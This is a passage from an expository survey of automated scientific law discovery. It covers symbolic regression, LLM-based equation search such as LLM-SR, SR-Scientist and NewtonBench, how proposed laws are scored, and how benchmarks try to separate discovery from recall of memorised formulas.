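In AI Feynman, the neural network only helps to simplify the problem. In 2020, Miles Cranmer and colleagues went further with a method called symbolic distillation. They built a network whose parts correspond to parts of a law, then found formulas for the network's parts.

One method uses a graph neural network, which represents each object as a point and each interaction as a link between two points. For particles that attract or repel each other, one part of the network takes a pair of particles and calculates a few numbers that act as a force. A second part adds up these numbers for each particle and predicts its acceleration. The training penalises the network for using more numbers than it needs. Once the network predicts well, a symbolic regression program searches for a formula that matches the first part's output.

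The search is much smaller if a program looks for a formula for the force between two bodies instead of the acceleration of each body. With ten bodies, the acceleration of any one depends on thirty coordinates and ten masses. The force between two bodies depends only on their two masses and their separation, which takes three coordinates to describe. Cranmer and colleagues recovered several known force laws from simulations and obtained a new formula for simulated dark matter.

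In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues applied the method to the solar system. They trained a graph neural network on thirty years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the large moons. They did not supply the masses, so the network had to learn a value for each body. PySR then found a formula for the force that was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation.

However, the researchers built in Newton's second and third laws, which say that force equals mass times acceleration and that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. They also assumed that the force law was the same at every place and in every direction. The program still had to find how the force depends on mass and distance, which is a substantial result but a smaller problem than Newton's. Distillation can also give a wrong formula if the network has learned the wrong thing, because the formula describes the network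 rather than the planets. If a large body were missing from the data, for example, the network might attribute its pull to the other bodies.

### Language models as authors of formulas

None of these programs uses the meaning of its variables. A physicist who sees columns for position, velocity and acceleration will probably think of springs and friction, but PySR processes them only as three lists of numbers. A language model can use the variable names, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes as an alternative to searching blindly through expression trees.

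Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, introduced a system that works in a loop:

1. A language model receives a short description of the problem and the variables, together with two of the better formulas found so far.
2. It writes four new formulas as short computer programs, leaving the constants blank. For an oscillator, it might write a·sin(bt) − cv³.
3. An ordinary numerical optimiser finds the values of a, b and c that fit the data best.
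4. The system scores the results and stores any formulas that improve on the earlier ones. Then it returns to the first step, preferring accurate and short formulas as examples.

The language model therefore replaces mutation and crossover. Shojaee and colleagues tested LLM-SR on two oscillators with unusual equations, the growth of *E. coli* bacteria, and real measurements of how aluminium stretches. They ran it for about 2,500 rounds, while the older search programs had more than 2 million. They measured error as the average squared error divided by the variance of the true values, so always guessing the average would score about 1. For bacterial growth outside the range of the training data, PySR scored 1.01, while LLM-SR scored 0.026 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 0.0037 with Mixtral, a model anyone can download.

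On the second oscillator, LLM-SR with Mixtral was less accurate than PySR both inside and outside the range. The optimiser and the repeated attempts were also essential to LLM-SR. With GPT-3.5 on the same oscillator, the error inside the range was about 0.0000002. It rose to 0.10 when the model wrote formulas without learning from earlier attempts, and to 0.38 when the model had to choose the constants itself.

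In LLM-SR, the language model never examines the data directly. *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) instead uses an agent with two tools. One runs code the agent writes to analyse the data, and the other fits the constants in a proposed formula and reports the error. The agent might calculate some averages, try a formula, look at where its predictions go wrong, and add a term to correct them. The search runs for up to 40 rounds of up to 25 turns each, and the best formulas from each round carry over to the next.

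Xia and colleagues used 129 made-up problems from *LLM-SRBench* (2025), a collection of equation-finding tests. A problem counted as solved if the predictions were within 1 per cent of the true values, ignoring the worst 5 per cent of predictions. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, SR-Scientist solved 63.6 per cent. LLM-SR solved 28.2 per cent with the same model, and PySR solved 29.5 per cent. Xia and colleagues report that SR-Scientist beat earlier methods by 6 to 35 percentage points with four of the five models they tried. Most of the gain with GPT-OSS-120B came from the data-analysis tool, since the score fell to 35.7 per cent without it.

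SR-Scientist rarely found the true formula, though. At best, it did so for 10 of the 129 problems (7.75 per cent), compared with 6 for PySR. SR-Scientist's accuracy dropped considerably when Xia and colleagues added noise, although it stayed ahead of the other methods. People still supplied the table of relevant variables, as they did for BACON.

### Are language models better than PySR?

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, compared how well four language models found equations for nonlinear dynamical systems, such as oscillators whose restoring force is not proportional to their displacement. Each model worked in a loop like LLM-SR's for up to 1,000 rounds. They also ran PySR with its recommended default settings and a similar amount of computation. They counted a system as solved only if every prediction was within 10 per cent of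 the true value. The error columns use the same measure as the LLM-SR tests, so lower is better.

| Method | Solved inside the training range | Solved outside it | Error inside | Error outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PySR | 13.8% | 3.4% | 1.08 | 476 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.2% | 48.3% | 0.039 | 275 |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% | 51.7% | 0.006 | 266 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.6% | 51.7% | 0.004 | 1,009 |
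| GPT-5-chat | 48.3% | 34.5% | 0.038 | 91,118 |

The language models solved far more systems. The percentages are consistent with a test of 29 systems, in which case PySR solved one outside the range and GPT-5 solved fifteen. The top three models would then differ by only one system in either column, too little to rank them.

The results outside the range, shown in the last column, were worse. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-chat had larger errors there than PySR, and even the best score was hundreds of times worse than guessing the average. These scores are themselves averages, which a few very inaccurate formulas can dominate. The language models also tended to write long formulas. For one oscillator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced nine terms with ten adjustable constants, while PySR's formula had four constants. Extra terms can improve the fit inside the range but become very large outside it. The language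 models also had a description of the task, which PySR could not use.

The results from 2026 are more mixed. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) used problems made by rearranging known physics formulas, with the older GPT-4o-mini as the language model. PySR found the correct formula in 37.8 per cent of cases and LLM-SR in 31.5 per cent, although LLM-SR's predictions were more accurate on average. A new agent, KeplerAgent, which chooses settings for PySR, found it in 35.1 per cent of cases with one attempt and 42.3 per cent with the best of three.

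Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, tested this division of labour more directly, using GPT-5.1 on 74 formulas from the AI Feynman collection. The model either wrote the formulas itself or chose the variables, operations and maximum complexity for PySR to search with. When the model wrote the formulas, 89.2 per cent of predictions were within 10 per cent of the true value, compared with 92.2 per cent for PySR alone and 95.8 per cent for PySR with settings chosen by the model. LLM-SR also reached 89.2 per cent, but used about 24 times as much text from the language model as was needed when the model chose PySR's settings.

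PySR looks much better here than in Song and colleagues' test, for at least two reasons. The formulas are mostly short ones from physics textbooks, and the score counts individual predictions, so a formula gets partial credit when some of its predictions are wrong. The differences between the leading methods are small compared with the variation from one formula to another. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can prevent PySR from finding the true law, if the language model leaves out an operation that the law needs.

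An agent that can do its own calculations may write better formulas. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran several agents in parallel, which experimented on the data and shared their best formulas. On twelve problems from LLM-SRBench, their system recovered the structure of eleven laws, six exactly and five with negligible extra terms. SR-Scientist recovered six, LLM-SR three and PySR one. Every system that used a language model used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. AgenticEvolve and SR-Scientist each cost about $6.50 for the whole set, while LLM-SR cost $111 because the model reasoned at length before every formula. Peng and colleagues ran each method only once per problem, so the exact ranking could change if the runs were repeated.

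One problem shows why the experiments help. It described a population whose growth rate included a term c·sin(ωt), with ω about 0.776. The standard optimiser kept settling on the wrong frequency, so even the right formula scored badly if the optimiser had to fit ω. The agents instead tried many frequencies, fitted the other constants for each, and kept the frequency with the lowest error. Two of the three agents had the exact structure in the first formula they submitted.

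On three problems about materials, no method could have recovered the full law from the data. The formulas depended on temperature and on strain, which is how far a material has stretched, but in every data set the temperature was exactly 273 plus 500 times the strain. Because the two always changed together, no method could separate their effects. Peng and colleagues therefore asked only for their combined effect under that fixed relationship, and on one of the three problems none of the five methods found even that.

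## How is a proposed law scored against a known one?

Researchers can score a proposed law on predictive fit (how closely its outputs match observations) or on structural recovery (whether it has the same mathematical form as the true law). The two scores can be very different. SR-Scientist, for example, usually predicted well but rarely found the true formula.

A small example shows how this happens. With the distance x in AU and the period y in years, Kepler's third law is y = x^1.5. Suppose a program receives three imaginary planets at distances of 1, 2.25 and 4, with periods of 1, 3.375 and 8. As with BACON's made-up planets, a quadratic also passes through all three points:

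y = 0.2476x² + 1.0952x − 0.3429

Between x = 1 and x = 4, this quadratic stays within about 1 per cent of Kepler's law. At x = 100 it gives a period of about 2,585 years, but Kepler's law gives 1,000.

### Error on held-out data

The usual measure of predictive fit is the one from the LLM-SR tests, called the normalised mean squared error, or NMSE:

NMSE = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Each yᵢ is a true value from the held-out data, ŷᵢ is the law's prediction for it, and ȳ is the average of the true values. Perfect predictions score 0. Many papers report R² instead, which is 1 − NMSE, so 1 is perfect and a negative number means the law predicts worse than guessing the average every time.

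The quadratic has an NMSE of 0.00013 and an R² of 0.9999 on held-out planets at x = 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, which are within the range of the original three. Its NMSE rises to 5.6 and its R² falls to −4.6 on planets at x = 16, 36, 64 and 100. Astronomers who could measure periods only out to x = 4, and only to within 2 per cent, could hardly tell the quadratic from Kepler's law by its fit.

The score also depends on how far outside the range the test goes. At x = 5 the quadratic is only 1.3 per cent too high, so an examiner who stopped there would probably pass it. If the test goes much further out, squaring the errors lets one point dominate the score. Here the planet at x = 100 accounts for 88 per cent of the total squared error outside the range. Some benchmarks instead count the predictions that fall within a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the quadratic passes as far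 as about x = 9 and fails everywhere beyond that.

### Symbolic equivalence and SRBench

An examiner can test structural recovery directly by having a computer algebra program subtract one formula from the other and simplify the result. If the result is zero, the formulas are equivalent. The quadratic fails this test because subtracting x^1.5 from it leaves four terms.

For a long time, researchers tested their equation-finding programs on different problems and by different standards. La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021) introduced a common benchmark, SRBench, in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*. They ran 14 symbolic regression methods and 7 other machine-learning methods on 252 problems. For 122 of these, no true formula was known, so SRBench scored only accuracy and simplicity. The other 130 came from known formulas, mostly from the AI Feynman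 collection, and for these SRBench also reported a solution rate, the percentage of problems on which a method's formula matched the true one.

Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022) note in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* that SRBench accepted formulas that differed from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor. It would therefore accept 2x^1.5 in our example, although every prediction would be double the true value. This is somewhat reasonable, because 2x^1.5 is Kepler's law for planets around a star with a quarter of the Sun's mass.

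SRBench let each method supply its own measure of complexity for the simplicity score, and *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) points out that this made the figures impossible to compare. The paper instead simplifies each formula with SymPy, a free computer algebra program, and counts the nodes in its expression tree. A node is any operation, variable or constant. The formula x^1.5 has three nodes (the power operation, x and 1.5), and the quadratic has ten. An examiner can calculate this score without knowing the true law, so it is useful for real data. But the score does not measure accuracy, so the formula y = 4, which has one node, scores better than both.

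### Edit distance and SRSD

Matsubara and colleagues had two main complaints about this way of testing: the solution rate treats a formula with one wrong term the same as one that is wrong throughout, and the data did not resemble real measurements. In the AI Feynman tables, most variables took random values between 1 and 5, including the speed of light, which is a constant. Friction (a coefficient times a force) and the force on an electric charge (a charge times a field) became the same problem, since both tables contained two numbers between 1 and 5 and their product. About a quarter of the problems had duplicates of this kind. Narrow ranges can also make the correct law hard to distinguish from others. If every speed in a table is far below that of light, for example, Einstein's formulas for moving observers give nearly the same numbers as the older ones they replaced.

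Their own benchmark, SRSD (symbolic regression for scientific discovery), has 120 data sets based on the same formulas, with realistic ranges and fixed constants. A second set of 120 adds irrelevant columns. Someone studying friction, for example, might record the area of contact and the speed, and a program should be able to leave them out.

SRSD also gives partial credit, using the edit distance between expression trees. This is the smallest number of nodes one must insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other. To normalise it, divide the number of edits by the number of nodes in the true tree and count anything above 1 as 1:

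normalised edit distance = min(1, edits / nodes in the true tree)

A score of 0 means the trees are identical. Turning x^1.5 into the quadratic takes eight edits (change 1.5 to 2, then add seven nodes), and 8/3 is above the maximum of 1, so the quadratic gets the worst possible score. In a user study, Matsubara and colleagues found that edit distance agreed with human judgements significantly better than an existing score did.

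The table compares the quadratic with two other wrong answers, using the same held-out planets as before.

| Score | Quadratic | 2x^1.5 | x² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NMSE inside the range (0 is best) | 0.00013 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| NMSE outside the range (0 is best) | 5.6 | 2.6 | 186 |
| Correct under SRBench's rule | No | Yes | No |
| Normalised edit distance (0 is best) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Complexity in nodes (the true law has 3) | 10 | 5 | 3 |

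Each answer is best on at least one score. The formula x² is the closest to Kepler's law by edit distance, since only the exponent is wrong, but it gives a period of 10,000 years at x = 100. A single score can therefore be quite misleading, and the most informative results usually report both predictive error outside the range and some comparison of the formulas.

De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues later extended SRBench with experts' ratings of how easy the formulas were to interpret, and with separate tests of sub-tasks. In *Call for Action*, Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) describe the 2025 edition, which nearly doubled the number of methods, to 25 according to Cava Lab's *SRBench* page. They also want common rules for computing time and for tuning each program's settings. *LLM-SRBench* addresses the problem that language models may already know textbook formulas. Its 239 problems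 include familiar laws rearranged into unfamiliar forms, and the best system in the original tests recovered 31.5 per cent of the formulas.

Good results on these benchmarks do not always carry over to research. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that Thing and Koksbang tested 12 methods on 28 data sets from cosmology, and that most of the methods did poorly.

### Rubrics and LLM judges

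An LLM judge can compare a law stated in words with a formula, which SymPy cannot do. For example, it can match "the period rises eightfold whenever the distance quadruples", a fair statement of Kepler's law, with x^1.5. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and the score is the fraction of the available points that the judge awards. A judge can also assess whether an explanation makes sense, which is roughly the purpose of the explanation score in DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of simulated worlds.

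The result depends heavily on the rubric. If the rubric gives a point for saying that the period is proportional to the distance to the power 1.5, the quadratic should not get that point. If it requires only that the answer say periods rise faster than distances, the quadratic should get full marks. Benchmarks therefore often combine different kinds of score. SciLaws-Bench, for example, uses three for laws in real data.

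### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A large neural network can also predict well without showing any sign of having learned the right law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets moving under Newton's laws in 10 million solar systems. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its R² was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stayed still.

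They then checked whether the network would use Newton's law of gravitation on a related task. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The test had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the network, meaning they trained it further on a smaller data set, to output the strength of the force instead of the next position. This data set had 9,000 solar systems, plus two true forces from each of 1,000 test systems.
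2. The network predicted the force at other points in the test systems. Within each system only the distance changed, so the network mainly had to work out the effect of r.
3. PySR searched for a formula linking the predicted forces to m₁, m₂ and r.

They repeated the last step on five samples of the predictions and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance. As a control, they replaced the network with a simple method that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities. PySR found Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

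The control had an advantage, because the network received only positions, and a light planet's mass barely affects its own orbit. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each noticeably moves the other. This time the formula was m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong. In a smaller test, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told the values were forces. Their predictions for the other points were mostly poor, though all three models are now well out of date.

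Two groups replied in February 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blamed the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates in a simpler simulation and added noise during training. To look for the force inside the network, they fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to the known force. When the network could use only the last two positions, the probe matched the force with an R² of about 0.999. When it could use 100 positions, the R² fell to about 0.9, but a probe for the dimensions of the planet's ellipse reached 0.998.

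Liu and colleagues call these the Newtonian and Keplerian models. The Keplerian model made better predictions, so choosing by predictive error would have meant rejecting the model that represented forces more accurately. Restricting the model to two positions also gives it a strong hint, because in Newton's mechanics the last two positions are enough to determine the next.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argued that the fine-tuning had erased what the network had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe without changing the network. The probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's predictions. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave a formula with a 1/r² term and an extra term that should not be there. They attributed the damage to narrow fine-tuning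 data, in which every star had the same mass. This is a reasonable criticism of a separate test that Vafa and colleagues ran on our solar system, but it explains the five wrong formulas less well, because the stars in the test that produced them ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as having learned a law. Vafa and colleagues argued that a probe can find information that the network does not use, so they tested what the network did with a new task. The replies give good evidence that such networks can represent forces. But the researchers had to know about forces to look for them, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so neither reply shows a network proposing Newton's law.

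### Errors in the scoring

Even a sensible scoring method can give the wrong result. The formula √(x³) equals x^1.5 for every positive x, but SymPy does not treat them as equal unless the user declares x positive, because they can differ for other values. An exact comparison would also reject x^1.4998, which is off by only 0.1 per cent at x = 100. With edit distance, the equivalent formula x × √x gets the worst possible score if it isn't simplified first. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* deals with this by listing acceptable forms of the answer for problems from SRSD.

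Grading errors can distort estimates of models' overall ability. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a Yale-led study, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-grade answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to questions from physics benchmarks. The questions had definite answers, so they tested problem-solving rather than finding laws, but the graders had the same difficulty recognising a correct formula. On four of the benchmarks, the original graders had rejected the model's answers to 250 of 502 questions.

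| Benchmark | Original grader | Answers rejected | Faulty question or answer key | Correct answer marked wrong | Real error by the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE-Physics | LLM judge | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | Edit distance | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Fixed rules | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Fixed rules and an LLM judge | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

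Only 12 of the 250 were real errors in physics. In one PHYBench problem, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the answer key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the edit-distance grader gave the model zero. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of the test Humanity's Last Exam, one key gave −√2 for a ratio that cannot be negative. The correct answer was 2 − √2, which the model had given. A PRISM-Physics question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector but gave no distance or speed.

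The figure of 12 understates how often the model is wrong, because a question from HLE-Physics or PHYBench entered the audit only if the original grader had rejected all of up to five attempts. After Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty questions and regraded the rest, the model's average score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent, which still leaves about a fifth of its answers wrong. The classification also involved judgement. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer decided. In most of these disagreements, neither reviewer blamed the model, and they differed only on whether the grader or the benchmark was at fault.

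LLM judges were much less likely than fixed rules to reject a correct answer. Correct answers made up 88 of the 130 rejections on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use fixed rules, but only 7 of the 120 on the two benchmarks that used a judge. A judge can also be too lenient, but the audit could not measure this because the physicists re-graded only rejected answers. The corrected scores also come from an LLM judge, so they are too high if it accepted wrong answers. An examiner can check for leniency by giving the judge plausible wrong answers, such as the quadratic with an R² of 0.9999, and counting how many it accepts.

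## How can a test separate discovery from recall?

The formulas in the AI Feynman collection come from published physics lectures, so a language model has probably been trained on most of them many times. If someone tells the model that a table gives the force between two masses at various distances, it can write F = Gm₁m₂/r² without using the data and leave an optimiser to fit G. It will get full marks for structural recovery and an almost perfect predictive fit, and nobody could tell from either score that it had recalled the formula. This problem is called contamination, meaning that the test's answer was in the model's training data.

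PySR is not trained on text, so it cannot recall equations from its training as a language model might. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) therefore warns that when language models do well on SRBench and SRSD, part of the score may come from memory.

### Asking for the formula before showing the data

The simplest check is a data-blind test, in which the model gets the problem description and variable names but no numbers. If it still produces the right formula, it may have remembered the formula or derived it from others it remembered, but neither would be a discovery from observations.

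Failing a data-blind test is weaker evidence. A model may remember five formulas that fit the description and need the data only to pick one. It would probably fail the blind test, even though picking a remembered formula is closer to recall than to discovery.

The way a search proceeds can also reveal recall. *LLM-SRBench* had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, repeatedly propose formulas for 100 Feynman problems. The error fell suddenly within the first few attempts, which the paper interprets as a sign of memorised answers. Easy problems would also produce a sudden fall, but the rearranged versions of these formulas proved much harder, even when they were no longer than the originals.

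Other checks change the problem by rearranging the law, hiding what the variables mean, or altering the law so that the remembered version is wrong. SciLaws-Bench uses real data, so it can't alter the laws and has its own audit for recall. Some researchers have instead trained models only on old text.

### LLM-SRBench

LLM-SRBench has two parts, and they deal with recall differently. LSR-Transform rearranges known formulas. For example, the average energy E stored in a driven oscillator is

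E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x²

where m is the mass, ω the driving frequency, ω₀ the natural frequency and x the amplitude. The rearranged problem asks for the mass:

m = 4E / ((ω² + ω₀²)x²)

The designers got 471 candidates from the 100 Feynman formulas. They kept 111, mostly by dropping those that were much longer than the originals.

LSR-Synth adds invented terms to standard ones. In a chemistry problem about how fast a substance with concentration A is used up, −kA² is a standard term and sin(√A) is an invented one. OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested both kinds of term. The designers checked that a computer could solve each combined equation, and GPT-4o then judged whether it was new. Finally, two experts checked that it was plausible. This produced 128 problems in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. (The version that Xia and colleagues used for SR-Scientist has 129.)

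An LLM judge, also GPT-4o, decided whether each proposed formula had the right structure, ignoring the values of the constants. It agreed with human evaluators on 123 of 130 sampled problems.

The best score at publication, 31.5 per cent, was for LSR-Transform only, where LLM-SR solved 35 of the 111 problems using GPT-4o-mini. The same language model solved eight without any data. On LSR-Synth, the best score ranged from 9.9 per cent in physics to 28.1 per cent in materials science. Without data, the models scored zero in every field, except that one scored 4.5 per cent in physics.

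Newer models have made the LSR-Transform score hard to interpret. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) repeated the data-blind test with several of them. GPT-4.1 solved 35.1 per cent of the problems without the data, more than the best original system had solved with it. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 34.2 per cent. On the oscillator problem, o4-mini's answer started from the familiar formula for the energy, averaged it over a cycle and solved for m. Rearranging a formula therefore does little to stop a model that can do algebra from relying on recall.

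LSR-Synth separates discovery from recall better, but a language model suggested its invented terms, so another language model with similar training may tend to suggest the same ones. Models score near zero when they are not shown the data, so they cannot guess the whole equation, but they might still guess some of its terms.

It is unclear how much scores have improved since. Several later papers, including *RISR* (2026) and *L2G-SR* (2026), emphasise predictive fit, which is not comparable with the 31.5 per cent. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) does report structural recovery, as judged by GPT-5, and found single-digit percentages for every method it tried. SR-Scientist's best result was also low, at 10 of 129. AgenticEvolve scored much higher, at 11 of 12, but those 12 problems are only 5 per cent of the benchmark.

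### Hiding what the variables mean

PhysGym, which Chen, Piekos and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the law the same and varies what the agent knows about it. At the most informative level, the agent receives a description of the physical situation and the names and meanings of the variables. Lower levels remove first the description and then the meanings, and the lowest replaces the names with arbitrary symbols. The agent can run the same experiments at every level. Success rates generally fell as the agents received less information.

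A fall of this kind measures more than recall. Someone who knows that a column is a distance can reasonably expect a force to weaken as the distance grows, and can check that the units of a formula match. Human scientists routinely use such knowledge. Success with arbitrary symbols is more informative, because the model then has only the data to work from.

### How NewtonBench alters a law

Zheng and colleagues wanted problems in which scientific knowledge would still be useful but the remembered answer would be wrong. They started from 12 known laws, each from a different field of physics, and altered them by hand. A law altered on purpose in this way is called a counterfactual law. Each alteration changes an operation or a number in the formula, without adding variables. An easy law has one or two changes, a medium law has one or two more, and a hard law one or two more again. One of the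 three series for gravitation is:

| Level | Law |
| --- | --- |
| Original | F = Gm₁m₂ / r² |
| Easy | F = G′m₁m₂ / r^1.5 |
| Medium | F = G′(m₁m₂)² / r^1.5 |
| Hard | F = G′(m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5 |

The constant G′ has different units in each law so that the units on both sides of the equation still match. Each of the 12 laws has three series with three levels each, which gives 108 altered laws.

Each law appears in three kinds of system, which makes 324 tasks. In a "vanilla equation", the agent chooses the inputs and sees the law's output directly. In a simple system, the output passes through other equations before the agent sees a result. When the task is to find the speed of sound in a gas, for example, the agent sets the gas's properties, its temperature and the distance to a wall, and receives only the time an echo takes to return. The agent is told how the echo works, so it can calculate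 the speed as twice the distance divided by the time. A complex system usually has more of these intermediate steps.

The agent is told that the laws may differ from those of our universe, and it gets up to ten rounds of experiments with at most 20 measurements in each. The main score is the percentage of laws whose structure the agent recovers. An LLM judge checks the structure, ignoring the values of constants but not of exponents, so an exponent of 2.02 is wrong if the true one is 2. The judge agreed with human experts on 98.3 per cent of 120 test pairs.

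### Results by model and level

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models, with four runs each. The table gives the percentage of laws that each of five models recovered. The last column gives the average when the agent could also write and run Python code.

| Model | Vanilla, easy | Vanilla, hard | Complex, easy | Complex, hard | Average of all tasks | Average with code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
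| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 72.9 | 40.3 | 75.9 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 69.4 | 62.5 | 16.7 | 65.4 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6 | 60.4 | 50.0 | 4.9 | 53.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 2.8 | 43.4 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 18.9 |

The first four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4.1 is not, and it did badly even on easy laws, although it took about 81 measurements per task compared with GPT-5's 29.

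One of GPT-4.1's failures is an example of recall that contradicts the data. The hidden law was the easy one in the table of gravitation laws, in which force is inversely proportional to r^1.5. GPT-4.1 doubled the distance from 4 to 8 while keeping the masses fixed, and the force fell by a factor of 2.83, which is 2^1.5. GPT-4.1 still submitted the inverse-square law, under which the force would have fallen by a factor of 4.

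Published scores for models released in 2026 come mostly from small, cheap ones. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. With a plain agent, Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered 66.5 per cent of the laws, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 46.6 per cent and Gemini-3.7-Flash 37.7 per cent. When the agents had to record their hypotheses and the evidence for and against each, the scores rose to 72.1, 60.9 and 53.0 per cent. The best score on hard laws in complex systems was still only 17.6 per cent. None of these models is among the largest of 2026, so GPT-5's 75.9 per cent probably understates what the best current models can do.

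Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, report 67.6 per cent with the much older GPT-4o-mini. Their system chose experiments for which its current hypotheses predicted different outcomes, and used PySR to fit formulas to the results. They describe the measurements as coming directly from the hidden law, as in a vanilla equation, so their score may not be comparable with averages that include the harder systems.

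### Small amounts of noise

All of these results came from exact measurements. Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini with random errors in the measurements. At a noise level of only 0.0001, its accuracy fell by 12 to 16 per cent. It kept falling as the noise rose to 0.1, and access to code did not help. The predictive error hardly changed.

The strict rule about exponents may explain part of this, since a model gets no credit if it submits a best-fitting exponent of 1.998 instead of rounding it to 2. Such a model would have enough information but misjudge the form of the law.

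### Why a code tool can hurt

Running code more than tripled GPT-4.1's average but lowered the averages of the stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell the most, from 50.6 to 40.9 per cent. GPT-5's fall of 2.6 points could be due to chance.

Zheng and colleagues think that weaker models mainly need help with arithmetic, while stronger ones use code to refine a formula they should have abandoned. In one task, heat depended on a quantity c raised to the power 2.5. Without code, Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed that doubling c multiplied the heat by about 5.7, took a logarithm and got 2.5. With code, it tested formulas with whole-number exponents, found that none worked, and submitted the textbook law Q = mcΔT.

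Zheng and colleagues also counted words in the models' reasoning. After Gemini 2.5 Flash got access to code, phrases such as "what if" and "alternatively" became much rarer relative to words such as "confirm" and "verify". They call this evidence suggestive rather than causal, which seems right, since a model can consider alternatives without using those words.

Code also helped a weaker model in a later test. In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on medium-difficulty laws presented as vanilla equations. It recovered 4 of 24 without code and 9 of 24 with it.

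### Is an altered law only a small edit?

A counterfactual law keeps the original's variables and much of its form, so a model could recall F = Gm₁m₂/r² and use the data only to correct an exponent. That would be a much smaller achievement than finding a law without a template.

Zheng and colleagues reply that every kind of test has a drawback. Laws that a computer makes up from scratch cannot be recalled, but they have no connection to real science, and obscure real laws are too scarce for a large benchmark. They also ran a data-blind test on NewtonBench with GPT-4.1 and two other models, and all three scored zero, even with a hint that the law had been altered.

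This shows that the models could not recall the answers, but it does not answer the objection, because a model that remembers the template would still have to guess which alteration the designers had chosen. In one example, GPT-4.1's blind guess was m₁m₂/r³ and the true law was (m₁m₂)²/r^1.5. The guess was still an edit of Newton's law, as we would expect from a model that remembered the template.

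The fall in accuracy from easy laws to hard ones also does not show whether models discover laws or recall them, because hard laws are both further from the originals and more complicated, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

For many of the laws, a model needs neither a memory nor a scientific idea. Suppose that a force is a constant times powers of the masses and the distance. Taking logarithms gives

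ln F = ln C + a ln m₁ + b ln m₂ + c ln r

A law of this form has four unknowns (C, a, b and c), so routine algebra can find them all from four well-chosen exact measurements. Of the 108 altered laws, 47 have this form as written (21 of the 36 easy laws, 16 of the medium and 10 of the hard). Mandve and Fernando built such a fit into their system, along with other changes to how the agent worked, and GPT-4.1-mini's score without code on medium laws rose from 8.3 to 37.5 per cent. But neither of their two models ever recovered any of the altered laws for polarised light or the Bose–Einstein distribution (which gives the average number of particles at each energy), none of which is a simple product of powers.

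A model that finds an exponent this way has used the data, so its answer is not recall. But it has solved a much easier problem than most scientists face, because someone else chose the variables and the measurements were exact.

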